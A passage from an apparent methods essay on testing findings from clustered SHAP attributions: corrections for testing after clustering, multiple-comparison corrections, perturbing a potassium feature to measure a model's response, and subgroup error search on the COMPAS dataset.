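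*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extends the correction to k-means. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) extends it to differences in one feature at a time. The k-means version assumes that cases are independent and normally distributed around their true means. SHAP values, especially those of tree models, often don't meet these assumptions, so applying the correction to them directly would be hard to justify.

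Another approach splits each measurement instead of the set of cases. *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting for Testing-after-Clustering* (2024) describes a version for gene counts that produces one table for clustering and another for testing. According to *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024), such methods work with any clustering algorithm, but the two parts must be independent. There is no obvious way to split a SHAP value like this, so it is simpler to test something that played no part in the clustering, such as how many of the held-out patients returned to hospital.

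The number of tests matters as well. If the analyst compares the cluster with everyone else on 20 independent measurements, and none of them really differs, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.25% per test and the overall chance of a false positive to just under 5%. Every description or number of clusters that the analyst tried and dropped is also a kind of test, but people rarely count these.

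### Changing the suspected feature

To measure the model's response directly, which none of these tests does, the analyst can change the potassium reading and rerun the model. Lapuschkin and colleagues did much the same when they removed the source tag from a horse photograph.

The test should start every patient at the same potassium level. If predicted risk rises slowly at normal potassium levels and steeply at high ones, an extra unit will raise it more for patients whose potassium is already high, even if the model applies the same rule to everyone. So the analyst sets potassium to 4.5 for every patient, then to 5.5, and records how much each prediction changes. Suppose the predicted log-odds rise by 0.9 on average for patients with weak kidneys and by 0.3 for the others. Differences in the patients' actual potassium levels can't explain this gap, because the analyst used the same two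 values for everyone.

The choice of scale can create a false difference between subgroups. A rise of 0.5 in the log-odds moves a 50% risk to 62%, but a 5% risk only to 8%. An analyst who compared percentages would conclude that the model treats high-risk patients differently, even if it adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds.

The patients with weak kidneys may also be older or take more drugs, and one of these differences could explain the stronger response. The analyst can check by setting kidney function to normal and changing potassium again. If the response falls from 0.9 to 0.3, kidney function is responsible. Some of these altered patients may be unlike anyone in the training data, so the analyst should also check how many real patients resemble them.

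Yang and colleagues didn't run this kind of test, but the SHAP interaction values they reported give a partial answer. The two strongest interactions were only about 9% and 14% as large as the main effects involved, and plots showed no clear sign that one feature changed the effect of another. The model therefore seems to apply much the same rule to all the women. The cluster where migraine contributes most to the prediction probably contains younger women whose age lowers the prediction, rather than women whose brains the model treats as more sensitive to migraine.

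Changing the inputs tests only the model. To find out whether potassium is more dangerous for people with weak kidneys, the analyst has to check recorded outcomes in the held-out half and see whether the rate of return to hospital rises faster with potassium among patients with weak kidneys than among other patients. The analyst chose the description and the question in advance, so this is a single test that needs no correction. A positive result would support a real difference between the patients, but it wouldn't show that lowering their potassium would help.

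### Searching for subgroups directly

An analyst who mainly wants to know where a model makes mistakes can skip the attributions. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) divides each feature into ranges and lists every combination of conditions that covers at least a chosen share of the data. It then computes each subgroup's error rate and subtracts the overall rate. The paper tries this on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with a score for each one's risk of reoffending.

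| Subgroup | Wrongly predicted to reoffend, among those who didn't | Wrongly predicted not to reoffend, among those who did |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9% | 70% |
| Men under 25 with more than three earlier offences | 68% | 36% |
| White defendants over 45 charged with a minor offence | 1% | 100% |

The method describes every subgroup it finds, so nobody has to interpret a cluster. It can also find groups whose attributions look ordinary. But it misses groups below the minimum size, which was about 100 people here, and groups that the available features can't describe. It would also miss our patients with weak kidneys if the model's predictions were as accurate for them as for everyone else.

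A high error rate isn't evidence of differential treatment either. If a score adds fixed points for youth and for each earlier offence, whoever the defendant is, it will be high for young men with long records, including those who don't reoffend. Pastor and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the 59-point excess in wrong predictions among the three conditions. Age and earlier offences account for most of it, in similar amounts, and being male accounts for very little. This shows which conditions are associated with the errors, but the analyst would still have to change the inputs to test whether the model follows a different rule for this group.

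Such a thorough search creates a serious multiple-testing problem. The method can check 100,000 subgroups in seconds. If none of them differed from the average, about 5,000 would still pass a 5% test. Pastor and colleagues report a t-value for each subgroup but no correction for the number searched.

Their most extreme result would probably survive a correction for the number of subgroups searched. Its t-value of 6.1 implies that the 68% error rate comes from only 20 to 25 men who didn't reoffend. If these men's true error rate were 9%, the chance of so many errors would be less than one in a billion, which is tiny even after allowing for 100,000 subgroups. The exact rate is much less certain with so few men, so it would be sensible to measure it again on new defendants.
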